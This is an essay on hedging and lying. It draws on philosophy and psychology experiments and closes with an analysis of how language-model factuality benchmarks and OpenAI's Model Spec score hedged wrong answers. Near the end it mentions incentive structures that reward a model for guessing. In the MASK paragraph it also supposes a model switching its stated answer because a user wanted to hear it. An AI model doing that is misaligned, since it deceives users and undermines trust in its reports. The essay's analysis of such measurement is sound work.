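A dishonest speaker can tell the truth by accident. In another version of Turri and Turri's story, Jacob thinks Mary is at her brother's house, so he tries to mislead the agents by saying she is at the grocery store. Mary is actually at the grocery store. On the standard definitions, Jacob has still lied, because he believed his statement was false.

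In Turri and Turri's first experiment, 78 per cent of participants agreed that Jacob had lied or had not told the truth. Turri and Turri suspected that people were saying this to condemn his intentions, since a simple "no" might suggest that he had been honest, so they gave 167 people more options in a second experiment. When Jacob's statement was dishonest but true, 88 per cent said that he had tried to tell a lie and failed, and 5 per cent said that he had succeeded. In a third experiment, they asked 80 people whether he actually lied or only thought he did. Ninety per cent said that he actually lied when his statement was false, compared with 10 per cent when it was true. Turri and Turri conclude that a lie has to be false.

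Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied in 2016 with an experiment whose results again supported the standard definition. Turri and Turri's questions also call for caution. A participant could say that Jacob "failed to tell a lie" because he failed to deceive anyone, since he sent the agents straight to Mary. The third experiment avoids the word "failed", but participants first had to say whether Jacob's statement was "objectively" true or false, which may have encouraged them to make their second answer match. The original yes-or-no question was not neutral either, and different questions probably bring out slightly different uses of the word "lie".

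Suppose Sally believes that Joe is in Berkeley and says "I think Joe is in Boston" to mislead George, but Joe has flown to Boston without telling her. The claim about Joe is true, but her report of her own opinion is false, so even people who believe that a lie has to be false could consistently call her a liar. If most participants said that she only *thought* she had lied, they would presumably be treating her remark as a claim about Joe, much as people treated "I think" in the strep throat and police inspector stories.

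### Lying and commitment

Several philosophers and linguists now define lying in terms of commitment. Meibauer (2023), in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, takes up the linguist Bart Geurts's definition of commitment. Under this definition, a speaker who commits herself to a claim entitles her hearer to act on it and to hold her responsible for the consequences if it is false. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, holds that a speaker lies if she intentionally communicates something she believes to be false and commits herself to it. He counts her as committed to a claim if she cannot consistently dismiss a demand to show that she knows it.

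If Sally tells George, "I think Joe is in Boston," and he asks how she knows, she can consistently answer, "I don't know, I only said I think so." By Viebahn's test, she is therefore not committed to the claim that Joe is in Boston, so she hasn't lied about where he is. But she can't dismiss the question "Do you really think so?" in the same way, because she said that she did. If she doesn't think so, her remark could therefore be a lie about her opinion, even though it is only misleading about Joe's location.

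Wiegmann and colleagues tested whether commitment explains what people call a lie. They used fourteen stories in which a speaker suggests something false, usually by saying something literally true. In one, a woman secretly smokes. When her husband finds her empty cigarette packet, she tells him that their friend Evelyn, a smoker, visited yesterday, which is true. Other participants read versions with plain lies or plain truths. The analysis covered 371 people, of whom 185 read the misleading versions.

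Ten of the fourteen misleading statements received average lie ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, though always below the ratings for the plain lies. This contradicts the common philosophical view that people cannot lie merely by suggesting something false. An earlier experiment by Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi had supported that view in eleven of fifteen cases, but it had only 20 participants.

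The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the speaker lied, was committed to the false suggestion, and made a factually false statement. The lie ratings come from 93 people who answered the lie question first, and the other ratings come from 92 people who answered it last.

| What the speaker said | What it falsely suggested | Lied | Committed | Factually false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
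| "I own one car" | He has only one (he has four) | 6.57 | 6.28 | 5.84 |
| "Evelyn was here yesterday, and she is a smoker" | The packet is Evelyn's | 5.62 | 6.12 | 1.70 |
| "I saw Ben kissing a woman" | She was not his wife | 5.29 | 5.80 | 2.11 |
| "Paul has been sick for two weeks" | The speaker has not met Paul lately | 4.46 | 4.71 | 1.62 |
| "I believe that he has a girlfriend" | The speaker does not know for certain | 2.98 | 3.52 | 2.83 |

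Across the fourteen stories, lie ratings correlated closely with commitment (0.87) but only loosely with factual falsity (0.46, not statistically significant). People were quite willing to call a statement a lie even when it was not factually false. So their reluctance to call a "might" claim false doesn't show that they would also refuse to call it a lie.

One unusual story can strongly affect a correlation based on fourteen averages, and the "I believe" story has by far the lowest ratings for both lying and commitment. Without that story, the correlation recalculated from the published averages is about 0.79, so the relationship does not depend on that story alone. It is less clear how participants understood the question about commitment. Few people would ordinarily say that someone "committed himself to the claim" that a woman was not Ben's wife, and some participants may have thought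 the question was another way of asking whether he had lied.

### Direct evidence about hedges

The "I believe" story comes closest to a direct test. Pam is still in love with Mark and asks Tom how Mark is doing. Tom knows for certain that Mark has been in a relationship for six months, but he hates to see Pam upset, so he says, "I believe that he has a girlfriend." Across all 185 participants, the story's average lie rating was 3.14, the only one of the fourteen averages significantly below the midpoint.

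This fits Marsili's view that we are lenient towards people who understate their confidence, but there are other possible reasons for the low rating. Tom meant to be kind, and participants judged his behaviour the least morally objectionable of the fourteen. Many also doubted that he had falsely suggested he didn't know; agreement that he had averaged only 3.70. More importantly, Tom believes the embedded claim, and it is true. The deceitful Sally believes that Joe is *not* in Boston, which is a much more serious kind of insincerity.

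No published experiment appears to have tested whether people think a speaker is lying when she says "might", "probably" or "I think" about something she believes is false. Researchers have mostly studied other indirect ways of deceiving people. For example, *Lying is the Most Fun a Girl Can Have With Presupposition* (Cooney, 2025) examines false claims that a speaker takes for granted instead of stating.

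Hedging weakens commitment, so if lie judgements follow commitment, an insincere "I think Joe is in Boston" should get lower lie ratings than an insincere "Joe is in Boston". This prediction is tentative because the evidence is indirect. Even if it holds, most people would probably still say that Sally lied, since Jamie and the other speakers who added caveats lost only about half a point. Their answer could well depend on whether an experimenter asked if she had lied about where Joe was or about what she thought.

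There is much less evidence about "might". The caveats in Arico and Fallis's stories came with unqualified claims, and Tom's "I believe" expresses more confidence than "might" does. Marsili's judgement that Pablo did not lie about the rain in Madrid is one philosopher's intuition. Most theories of the literal meaning of "might" suggest that he did lie, since he had ruled out the possibility he mentioned.

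## Whether hedging protects a speaker who turns out wrong

People seldom call "might" claims false, and they judge whether a claim is false separately from whether it should be retracted, but neither finding shows whether a hedge protects the speaker's reputation. George may agree that Sally's statement "Joe might be in Boston" was a fair thing to say and still ask someone else next time, because she evidently doesn't keep track of Joe. He may also call a statement false and trust the speaker as much as before, if anybody would have made the same mistake. Psychologists have directly tested whether hedging protects a speaker's reputation, and their results seem to conflict.

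### McCready's theory

McCready proposed in a 2015 book, *Reliability in Pragmatics*, that hedges serve to protect reputations. On this theory, hearers remember whether each source's claims proved true, and a source's reliability is the proportion that did. People with relevant but uncertain information are unhelpful if they keep quiet, but if they speak and are wrong, their record suffers, and after enough mistakes others stop listening to them. Hedging lets them share the information without the claim counting toward their record.

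McCready distinguishes two ways of hedging. "I suspect that it is cold outside" weakens the claim to one the speaker's evidence can support. "I might be wrong, but Palin is not going to be elected" makes the claim at full strength and adds a disclaimer. Some people find the second sentence odd unless the speaker also weakens the claim, as in "I might be wrong, but I think Palin is not going to be elected". McCready calls this a double hedge, and it should protect a speaker especially well.

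Van Elswyk accepts that hedges affect reputations but denies that this is their purpose. A speaker who avoids risking their reputation gives listeners no benefit and some reason to suspect deceit. If hedges did nothing else, listeners would ignore them and speakers would stop using them. English also has phrases that protect a speaker's reputation without weakening the claim, such as "You didn't hear this from me, but". Van Elswyk thinks hedges survive because they warn listeners of a risk.

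Speakers seem to expect some protection from hedging, though they could be mistaken. *Someone told me* (2019) reports four studies, in four languages, in which participants who chose to lie presented the lie with a phrase marking its source or certainty.

### Six experiments on hedged claims

Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, tested the theory on participants in the United States. In the first four experiments, people read a short description of a source, such as "Michael is a clinical nurse specialist", and rated the source's reliability from 0 to 10. They then imagined the source telling them something implausible, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rated the source again. Some participants read the claim as a bare assertion, while others read it after "I suspect that" (in the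 first three experiments) or "I might be wrong, but I think" (in the fourth). Participants never learned whether the claims were true.

Ratings fell substantially in every group, by between 0.6 and 1.3 standard deviations of the change in ratings, and hedging made no significant difference. In a Bayesian analysis of all four experiments, the data were between 6 and 12 times more probable if hedging had no effect than if it had one, depending on the effect size assumed beforehand. Participants had noticed the hedges. When Collins and Hahn asked people in the fourth experiment to rate the claims' strength from 0 to 10, the averages were 8.02 for bare assertions, 5.27 for "I suspect" and 4.96 for the double hedge.

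Collins and Hahn reasoned that finding a claim improbable is a milder version of knowing it to be false, so a hedge that helps when a claim is known to be false should also help when it seems improbable. But McCready's theory concerns claims that turn out to be wrong, and only the sixth experiment tested such claims. The fifth and sixth experiments shared a new design. About 200 people took part in each, and every participant rated the reliability of 20 sources once, on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group read only descriptions of the sources. The other three groups also read an implausible claim from each source, either unhedged or with one of the two hedges. In the sixth experiment, these three groups then read "Later you learn that what Michael told you was wrong", with the name changed for each source. The table shows the average ratings.

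| What the source said | Claim implausible, truth unknown | Claim revealed to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Bare assertion | 50.6 | 25.1 |
| "I suspect that…" | 48.9 | 21.8 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think…" | 49.1 | 30.0 |

The source of a bare assertion lost about 24 points when the claim was merely implausible and 52 when it proved wrong. Adding "I suspect" did not reduce these losses. The double hedge reduced the loss from a wrong claim by about 5 points, or roughly a tenth. Because the 95 per cent intervals for the double hedge (25.0 to 35.7) and the bare assertion (20.7 to 30.5) overlapped, Collins and Hahn concluded that there was no clear evidence that the double hedge protected the source.

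### What the null result excludes

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the groups as independent, puts the effect of the double hedge between 2 points of harm and 12 points of protection. Even 12 points is less than a quarter of the loss. At least for claims like these, the result therefore rules out the strongest form of McCready's theory, in which speakers lose nothing when a hedged claim turns out wrong. Hedging may still provide a modest benefit.

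By the same calculation, the double hedge's advantage over "I suspect" is between 1 and 15 points, so the choice of hedge may well matter, though Collins and Hahn call this weak evidence. The first four experiments give a more precise estimate because together they compare 220 people who read hedged claims with 223 who read unhedged ones. Their published statistics imply that hedging raised ratings by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and may have lowered them.

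These results should not be extended to every hedged claim, because Collins and Hahn deliberately chose claims that a reliable source would be unlikely to make. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose George thinks Sally is equally likely to be a good source or a poor one. Good sources are wrong in 5 per cent of their bare assertions, and poor sources in 40 per cent. When they hedge, good sources are wrong 40 per cent of the time and poor sources 50 per cent. If Sally makes a bare assertion that proves wrong, the probability that she is a good source drops from 50 to 11 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.45). If she hedged, it drops only to 44 per cent (0.40 divided by 0.90), because good sources are also often wrong when they hedge.

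This protection disappears if a good source would hardly ever make the claim, even with a hedge. A competent nurse would not suspect that valium is one of the best remedies for a cough, so saying he suspects it harms Michael almost as much as asserting it would. By contrast, a well-informed friend could easily think that Joe was in Boston and be wrong. Collins and Hahn recognise that hedging might work better for plausible claims, as when a sports journalist tips a horse with an excellent record and it loses. But they doubt that such a reasonable mistake would harm the journalist even without a hedge.

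The wording of the sixth experiment may also have reduced the protection the hedges gave. Participants read "What Michael told you was wrong", which treats the claim about valium as the thing he told them. Some might have been inclined to say that Michael had only voiced a suspicion and so had not been wrong, but participants had already read that he was wrong. The sentence "Later you learn that valium does not help with coughs" would have been more neutral.

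### Witnesses and colleagues who were sure and wrong

Other psychologists have found that how confident a speaker sounded strongly affects how people judge them after an error comes to light. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants found the confident witness more credible at first. When they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

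Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, report a similar experiment with 108 people online. Two witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger. Both were confident about the accident and the weather, but only one was confident about the passenger. Participants then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the passenger. Before learning this, 63 per cent believed the more confident witness's account of the accident over the other's, but only 22 per cent did afterwards.

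In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance of winning $50. Some participants read statements from two candidates, each describing their own performance in a practice round. One was confident of having beaten the vast majority of people, and the other expected to have scored below average. Both had scored below average. At first, 68 per cent of these participants chose the confident candidate, but after seeing the results, 60 per cent chose the cautious one. The table shows average ratings, on scales from 1 to 6, of the witnesses' credibility and the candidates' desirability as partners. It includes a replication with 201 people that used an age-guessing task.

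| Experiment | Confident speaker, before | Cautious speaker, before | Confident speaker, after | Cautious speaker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pozzi and Mazzarella, witnesses | 4.38 | 3.79 | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| Tenney and colleagues, partners | 4.39 | 3.19 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| Tenney and colleagues, replication | 4.22 | 3.43 | 2.56 | 3.09 |

The confident speakers lost more than one and a half points each time, while the cautious ones lost little or nothing. But the partner experiments are weaker evidence about hedging than they appear, because nobody in them made a hedged claim that proved wrong. The cautious candidate correctly predicted a poor score, so participants were comparing a false boast with an accurate forecast.

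Other participants in the experiment watched videos of the candidates instead of reading their statements. One actor spread his arms and spoke in a confident voice, while the other looked down and spoke timidly, and neither mentioned his score. After learning that both had done badly, 67 per cent of these participants still chose the confident actor. Tenney and colleagues explain that a speaker can plausibly deny having meant to express confidence through posture. Listeners apparently hold people more accountable for confidence stated in words than for confidence shown through posture or voice.

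The witness experiment is a better test, because the cautious witness did name the wrong man. That witness's rating didn't fall at all, but hedging may not fully explain this, since participants were rating the whole testimony and learned at the same time that the witness had been right about the weather.

### Good reasons for being wrong

Pozzi and Mazzarella then told participants that the man both witnesses had named had an identical twin, who was also a friend of the driver. The confident witness's credibility recovered to 4.07, about the same as the cautious witness's 3.94, and 63 per cent of participants again believed the confident one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found a full recovery in a 2008 version of the experiment. In Pozzi and Mazzarella's version, the confident witness remained slightly but significantly less credible than at the start.

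In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses had this time named the right man, but camera footage showed that neither could have seen his face. The confident witness's rating fell from 4.79 to 3.43, while the cautious witness's fell only from 4.10 to 3.94. So a speaker can lose trust over a true claim, and a hedge can prevent much of that loss when the evidence turns out to be weak. This does not fit a theory in which hearers simply count how many of a source's claims were true. Participants seemed to care more about whether the witness's confidence suited the evidence.

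### Why the results differ

The witness experiments gave participants a small track record to judge by. The cautious witness was right about the weather, which they were sure of, and wrong about the passenger, which they were unsure of, so their confidence matched their accuracy. Psychologists call this match calibration, and it is a reason to trust the parts of the testimony that the witness was sure about. Each of Collins and Hahn's sources made only one claim, so participants couldn't tell whether Michael saved "I suspect" for doubtful cases or used it all the time. McCready's theory is about reputations built over many exchanges, and neither set of experiments has tested it over a long series of hedged claims.

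The presence of a confident rival probably matters too. In the witness experiments, the same participants judged two people who differed mainly in how sure they were about a mistake they both made, so the difference would have been hard to miss. When participants must also choose which witness to believe, any loss for one is a gain for the other. Collins and Hahn's participants, by contrast, saw only bare assertions or only one kind of hedge. Collins and Hahn suggest that a hedge might work better if the conversation supplies the contrast. For example, if someone who has predicted rain is asked "Are you sure?" and answers "Well, I suspect it will", the hedge clearly means that they are not sure.

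The two sets of experiments also differ in that Collins and Hahn compared hedges with bare assertions, whereas Tenney's and Pozzi's confident speakers stressed how sure they were. A speaker who says "I'm certain" does not necessarily sound surer than one who simply states the claim. In Teigen and Juanchich's *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (2024), people compared two men in a pub estimating driving distances. One said that the distance to a town was 50 miles, and the other said "I am certain" that it was 50 miles to a different town. Most people (58 per cent) thought the man who made the plain statement was more confident. But someone who stresses their certainty and is wrong may be judged more harshly for having stressed it. Without a third witness who simply names the passenger, we cannot tell how much of the gap between the witnesses comes from the hedge protecting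 one and how much from the stress on certainty harming the other.

Listeners who relied on a claim may also blame the speaker more if it turns out wrong. In three experiments reported in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017), participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but they trusted the unconfident one more after the advice proved misguided. Advisers whom participants had followed because of their confidence also lost more trust when their advice failed than advisers followed because of their competence.

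Vullioud and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a commitment. An adviser who sounds sure invites others to rely on the advice, and they feel let down if it fails. On this account, hedging protects an adviser partly because fewer people rely on hedged advice. It might protect much less if a listener had no other information, followed the hedged advice and lost money. None of these experiments tested that case, and Collins and Hahn's participants did not act on any of the claims they read.

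Why listeners think the speaker hedged could also matter. Collins and Hahn describe an experiment in which a doctor tells a patient "you will possibly suffer from deafness soon". About 60 per cent of participants thought the doctor was being tactful rather than uncertain. If people took Michael's "I suspect" as a polite way of giving advice, it would have done little to excuse him.

### Forecasts that lean the wrong way

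A forecaster who calls an event "unlikely" is tentatively predicting that it will not happen. If it does happen, the forecaster can point out that unlikely events sometimes occur, but this may not satisfy listeners, who notice which outcome a phrase seems to favour as well as the probability it suggests. For example, "some possibility" draws attention to the event happening and "quite uncertain" to its not happening, even though they suggest similar probabilities.

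The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen tested how the wording of a forecast affects an expert's reputation in a 1988 experiment described by Collins and Hahn. One expert said it was possible that oil would reach $20 in October, and another said it was "not quite certain" that it would. Participants thought the first expert had a lower probability in mind. Yet after learning that oil had reached $20, they judged that the first expert had been more right. An expert can therefore seem less accurate despite giving the event a higher probability, apparently because the wording draws attention to the chance that it won't happen. "Unlikely" does this even more clearly, so it would probably offer little protection when the event occurs, although this experiment did not test it.

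### What a hedge costs before anyone knows

Whatever protection hedging offers, it can also make speakers less convincing while the facts are still in dispute. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (2021) sets out the argument that if people believe a claim partly because they could hold the speaker accountable for it, a speaker who accepts less responsibility should also be less convincing. In an experiment summarised by the legal website JD Supra, Jones and Strange (2019) altered testimony about a sexual assault in a simulated trial. Hedges made the witness less credible, particularly when the cross-examination drew attention to them. People were no more forgiving when the witness was recalling events from 15 years ago instead of 4, although the researchers had expected them to be.

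Hedging does not always make a speaker less credible. Teigen and Juanchich cite a finding that expressing uncertainty about an estimate in words reduced trust in the figure but not in its source. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students trusted scientists more when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own work, and considered them just as expert. People may expect such caution from a scientist but see it as a weakness in a witness describing their own experience.

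Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), a review of this research, concludes that sounding confident makes speakers more credible but backfires when listeners learn how accurate the speakers were. Whether hedging helps a reputation therefore depends partly on how often people check what the speaker said. In the experiment on choosing partners, the confident candidate, whose boast turned out to be false, led by 1.2 points on the six-point scale before participants saw the results and trailed by 0.4 afterwards.

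## How language model tests grade hedged wrong answers

People can judge a remark like Sally's false for one purpose and reasonable for another. But the designers of a test for language models (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) must decide in advance how to mark a hedged wrong answer, and the same rule then applies to every answer.

SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how it is marked, using the question of which Dutch player scored a goal in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose four models answer "Virgil van Dijk", "I think it was Virgil van Dijk", "It might have been Virgil van Dijk" and "I don't know". Another language model compares each answer with the correct one and labels it correct, incorrect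 or not attempted.

Other researchers have revised this scheme or built their own. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the test to 1,000 questions and rewrites the grader's instructions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original instructions but uses the labels to train models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) introduces FactForm, a grader that scores answers from 0 to 1. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, also ranks kinds of answer from best to worst.

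| Scheme | "Virgil van Dijk" | "I think it was Virgil van Dijk" | "It might have been Virgil van Dijk" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Training reward, Wang and colleagues | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| FactForm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Spec (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

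The FactForm row leaves out a tenth of the score, which depends on the grader's overall estimate that the answer is correct.

Only the Model Spec treats "I think it was Virgil van Dijk" as any better than "Virgil van Dijk", and no scheme distinguishes "I think" from "might", even though the two hedges sound very different. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how confident answers sounded from 0 to 100. Their instructions gave "I believe" a 60 and "It might have been" a 30 as examples.

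### The instructions for SimpleQA

The SimpleQA grader marks a wrong statement as incorrect even if it comes with a hedge such as "it is possible that" or "although i'm not sure, i think". Its instructions consist mostly of examples, many of them about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. An answer that gives both names counts as correct even if the model adds that it isn't sure and would have to check. "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" counts as incorrect, even with advice to confirm it.

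Wei and colleagues define an incorrect answer as one that contradicts the correct answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged", so the grader judges the embedded claim and ignores the hedge. Read literally, "I think it was van Dijk" and "It might have been van Dijk" need not contradict "It was Weghorst". The rule makes sense if the question at issue is who scored and the model is offering van Dijk as its answer. Most participants in the strep throat experiments took the doctor's hedged diagnosis in much the same way when the patient needed to know whether he was ill.

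Some expressions of uncertainty do change the mark. If the correct number is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted. "Malia" on its own is incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting to being unsure about the other child also counts as not attempted. In both cases, the extra words make the answer compatible with the truth without confirming it. The examples rule out treating "It might have been van Dijk" the same way, even though it is literally compatible with Weghorst having scored.

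An answer that includes a false statement is graded incorrect even if it also admits ignorance. One example answer admits to not knowing the names of Obama's children but adds that he has three. It is graded incorrect, although the question was only about their names. In the football example, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is also graded incorrect, even though it gives the right player first and without a hedge.

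Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader about only two. This suggests that the grader is generally reliable, but it is little evidence of how well the grader handles hedges, because they do not report how many of the 300 answers contained one.

Tao and colleagues used the instructions to mark answers to another set of questions as well as SimpleQA, and Wang and colleagues used them for six tests in 2026. When Wang and colleagues report results, they count "not attempted" as incorrect, which removes the only distinction the original scheme makes among answers that don't give the right name. Their training reward also gives −1 for both "I don't know" and a wrong name, so a model does better on average by guessing, however small its chance of being right.

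### When a guess pays

SimpleQA's own summary score gives models some reason to admit ignorance. If a model gets *c* questions right and *i* wrong, and does not attempt *n*, its F-score is

2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

This is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and "I don't know" adds only 1, so a wrong answer lowers the score roughly twice as much.

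But a right answer also adds 2 to the top, so guessing can raise the expected score even when the guess is probably wrong. Wei and colleagues show that a guess raises the expected score if the model has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. On a long test, the formula implies a lower threshold of half the model's F-score. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 38.4 per cent in 2024, would have gained by guessing whenever its chance of being right was above about 19 per cent.

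As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns none and a wrong answer loses 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. None of the models they tested got 90 per cent of its attempted questions right, so all of them would have scored below zero.

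Neither method rewards a model for marking which of its answers are guesses. Its score would be the same whether it added "I think" to only its uncertain answers, to every answer, or to none. Wei and colleagues measured confidence separately, by asking models to state it as a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but the percentages consistently overstated the models' accuracy.

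To find out whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers need to measure the two separately. If the grader gave credit for hedging when judging whether a claim was true, the comparison would count the hedge twice. Feng and colleagues designed FactForm for this kind of comparison. Under their instructions, an answer that expresses doubt and then names someone counts as committing to that name. Ignoring the hedge makes sense when confidence is counted elsewhere, but SimpleQA's main scoreboard doesn't count it.

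### Answers that name several candidates

A model can also hedge by listing possibilities. One example in the original SimpleQA instructions uses a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that offers Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia as possible answers is graded incorrect, even though the first pair is right.

Haas and colleagues found that the grader was sometimes inconsistent about whether a soft refusal or hedge counted as an attempt to answer. They collected answers from several models, had the grader mark each one ten times at a setting that makes its output vary a lot, and then read the answers whose marks differed most. In one such case, a model was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. It replied that it was a very long time but that the series gave no exact number. The expected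 answer was seven.

Under the new rule, a model may mention several candidates if it settles on one, and the grader then marks that one. If it settles on none, the answer counts as not attempted, so the answer about Malia, Sasha, Jackie and Joey has moved from the "incorrect" examples to the "not attempted" ones. The rule is meant to stop a model from getting credit by listing guesses until one is right.

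The rule achieves this, but it seems to have an odd side effect. "It might have been van Dijk" names one wrong player and is incorrect. "It might have been van Dijk or Depay, I'm not sure which" names two wrong players without choosing between them, so under the rule about multiple candidates it would be not attempted, which counts half as much against the F-score. A grader could still mark it incorrect because both candidates are wrong, but every list in the examples includes the right answer, so the examples don't show how to grade a list of only wrong ones.

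FactForm gives 0.25 to an answer that lists several candidates and 0 to "I don't know". SimpleQA counts the same list as an error, and SimpleQA Verified treats it as equivalent to not answering.

Haas and colleagues also reworded the rule about hedges. A hedged statement is now incorrect if it "commits to an incorrect answer", and the sentence about Obama's child James remains one of the examples. Under this rule, a model commits to an answer merely by naming one candidate and no others. Philosophers use a different sense of commitment when they define lying. By Viebahn's test, a speaker who says "It might have been van Dijk" has not committed herself to the claim that van Dijk scored.

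### Two meanings of "hedging"

Reports on these tests often use "hedging" to mean not answering a question. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) present four tests of factual accuracy from Google, one of which asks 2,104 short questions that models must answer without searching the web. They note that a model trying to get the most answers right should always guess, whereas measuring accuracy only on the questions it attempts "incentivizes hedging". They define a model's hedging rate as the percentage of questions it did not attempt, so a model that answered every question would have a hedging rate of zero even if it put "I think" in front of each answer.

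Haas and colleagues likewise label the share of questions not attempted "Hedged". The table below shows two pairs of models from these tests. The "wrong" column is 100 minus the percentages of correct and unattempted answers, and in FACTS it may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Test and model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Correct among attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
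| FACTS, o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 58.2% | 57.6 |
| FACTS, GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 64.3% | 59.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o | 34.4% | 3.0% | 62.6% | 35.5% | 34.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 54.1% | 28.3 |

GPT-5 got slightly fewer questions right than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but it was wrong much less often because it declined to answer more often. It therefore scored higher on both accuracy among attempted questions and the F-score. But the more cautious model does not always have the higher F-score. GPT-4o scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on this measure, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

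Accuracy among attempted questions has the opposite weakness, since a model could get a perfect score by answering one easy question and declining the rest. It scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer such as "I think it was van Dijk", but scores that answer the same as "Virgil van Dijk". Saying that such a test rewards hedging could mislead readers, because the test rewards declining to answer rather than saying "I think" or "might".

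### Truthfulness and honesty

Older tests of truthfulness gave more credit to non-committal answers. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, uses questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so even "I have no comment" qualifies. A separate rating for informativeness identifies models that score as truthful by saying nothing useful. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest because, as Haas and colleagues point out, modern models do too well on it for the results to distinguish them.

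By this standard, "I don't know" is a truthful answer to the football question and "Virgil van Dijk" is not. Hedged answers are harder to classify, because "I think it was van Dijk" could be either a true report of an opinion or a false, tentative claim about who scored. SimpleQA avoids this difficulty by grading whether the answer matches a reference, not whether the model has asserted a falsehood.

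Honesty tests measure whether a model's statements match its beliefs, rather than whether the statements are correct. MASK, a benchmark from 2025, uses a model's answers under neutral conditions to infer what it appears to believe. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else and checks whether its statement conflicts with that belief. If a model consistently names van Dijk under neutral conditions, it is honest when it says "I think it was van Dijk", though SimpleQA would mark the answer wrong. The same statement would be dishonest if the model named Weghorst under neutral conditions and switched to van Dijk because a user wanted to hear it.

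A low score on SimpleQA is therefore no evidence that a model lies, even if it states its errors confidently, just as Sally's mistake about Joe was no evidence that she lied. A high score on an honesty test also doesn't show that a model's hedges are informative, since a model could sincerely believe thousands of false things and state each one without hedging.

### OpenAI's ranking

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This keeps SimpleQA's three levels but splits the top and bottom ones by whether the model hedged. Hedging therefore lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one.

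OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. A model with a leading guess that could well be wrong should use phrases such as "I think", "I believe" or "It might be", and one with no leading guess should say "I don't know". Models should not give percentages unless asked for them.

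Not all the examples in the document follow the ranking. One asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely available online. The example matches the ranking at first. OpenAI approves of a model that says it isn't sure and recommends a tool. Answering "I believe it's" followed by the wrong string violates the guidelines, and giving the wrong string with no qualification is worse.

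In another example, the user poses a hard mathematics problem. One model gives a wrong answer, 337, but explains that it relied on an assumption it isn't sure about. Another tries two approaches and says it could not solve the problem. OpenAI describes both as having "minor issues", although the ranking places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer.

The examples probably differ in how much the user learns from the hedge. The mathematical answer identifies the doubtful step, so the user can check it. A model that doesn't remember the hash has practically no chance of guessing it, so "I believe" falsely suggests that its answer has a real chance of being right. If this is right, OpenAI also considers how informative a hedge is when it judges wrong answers, but the five-step ranking doesn't account for this.

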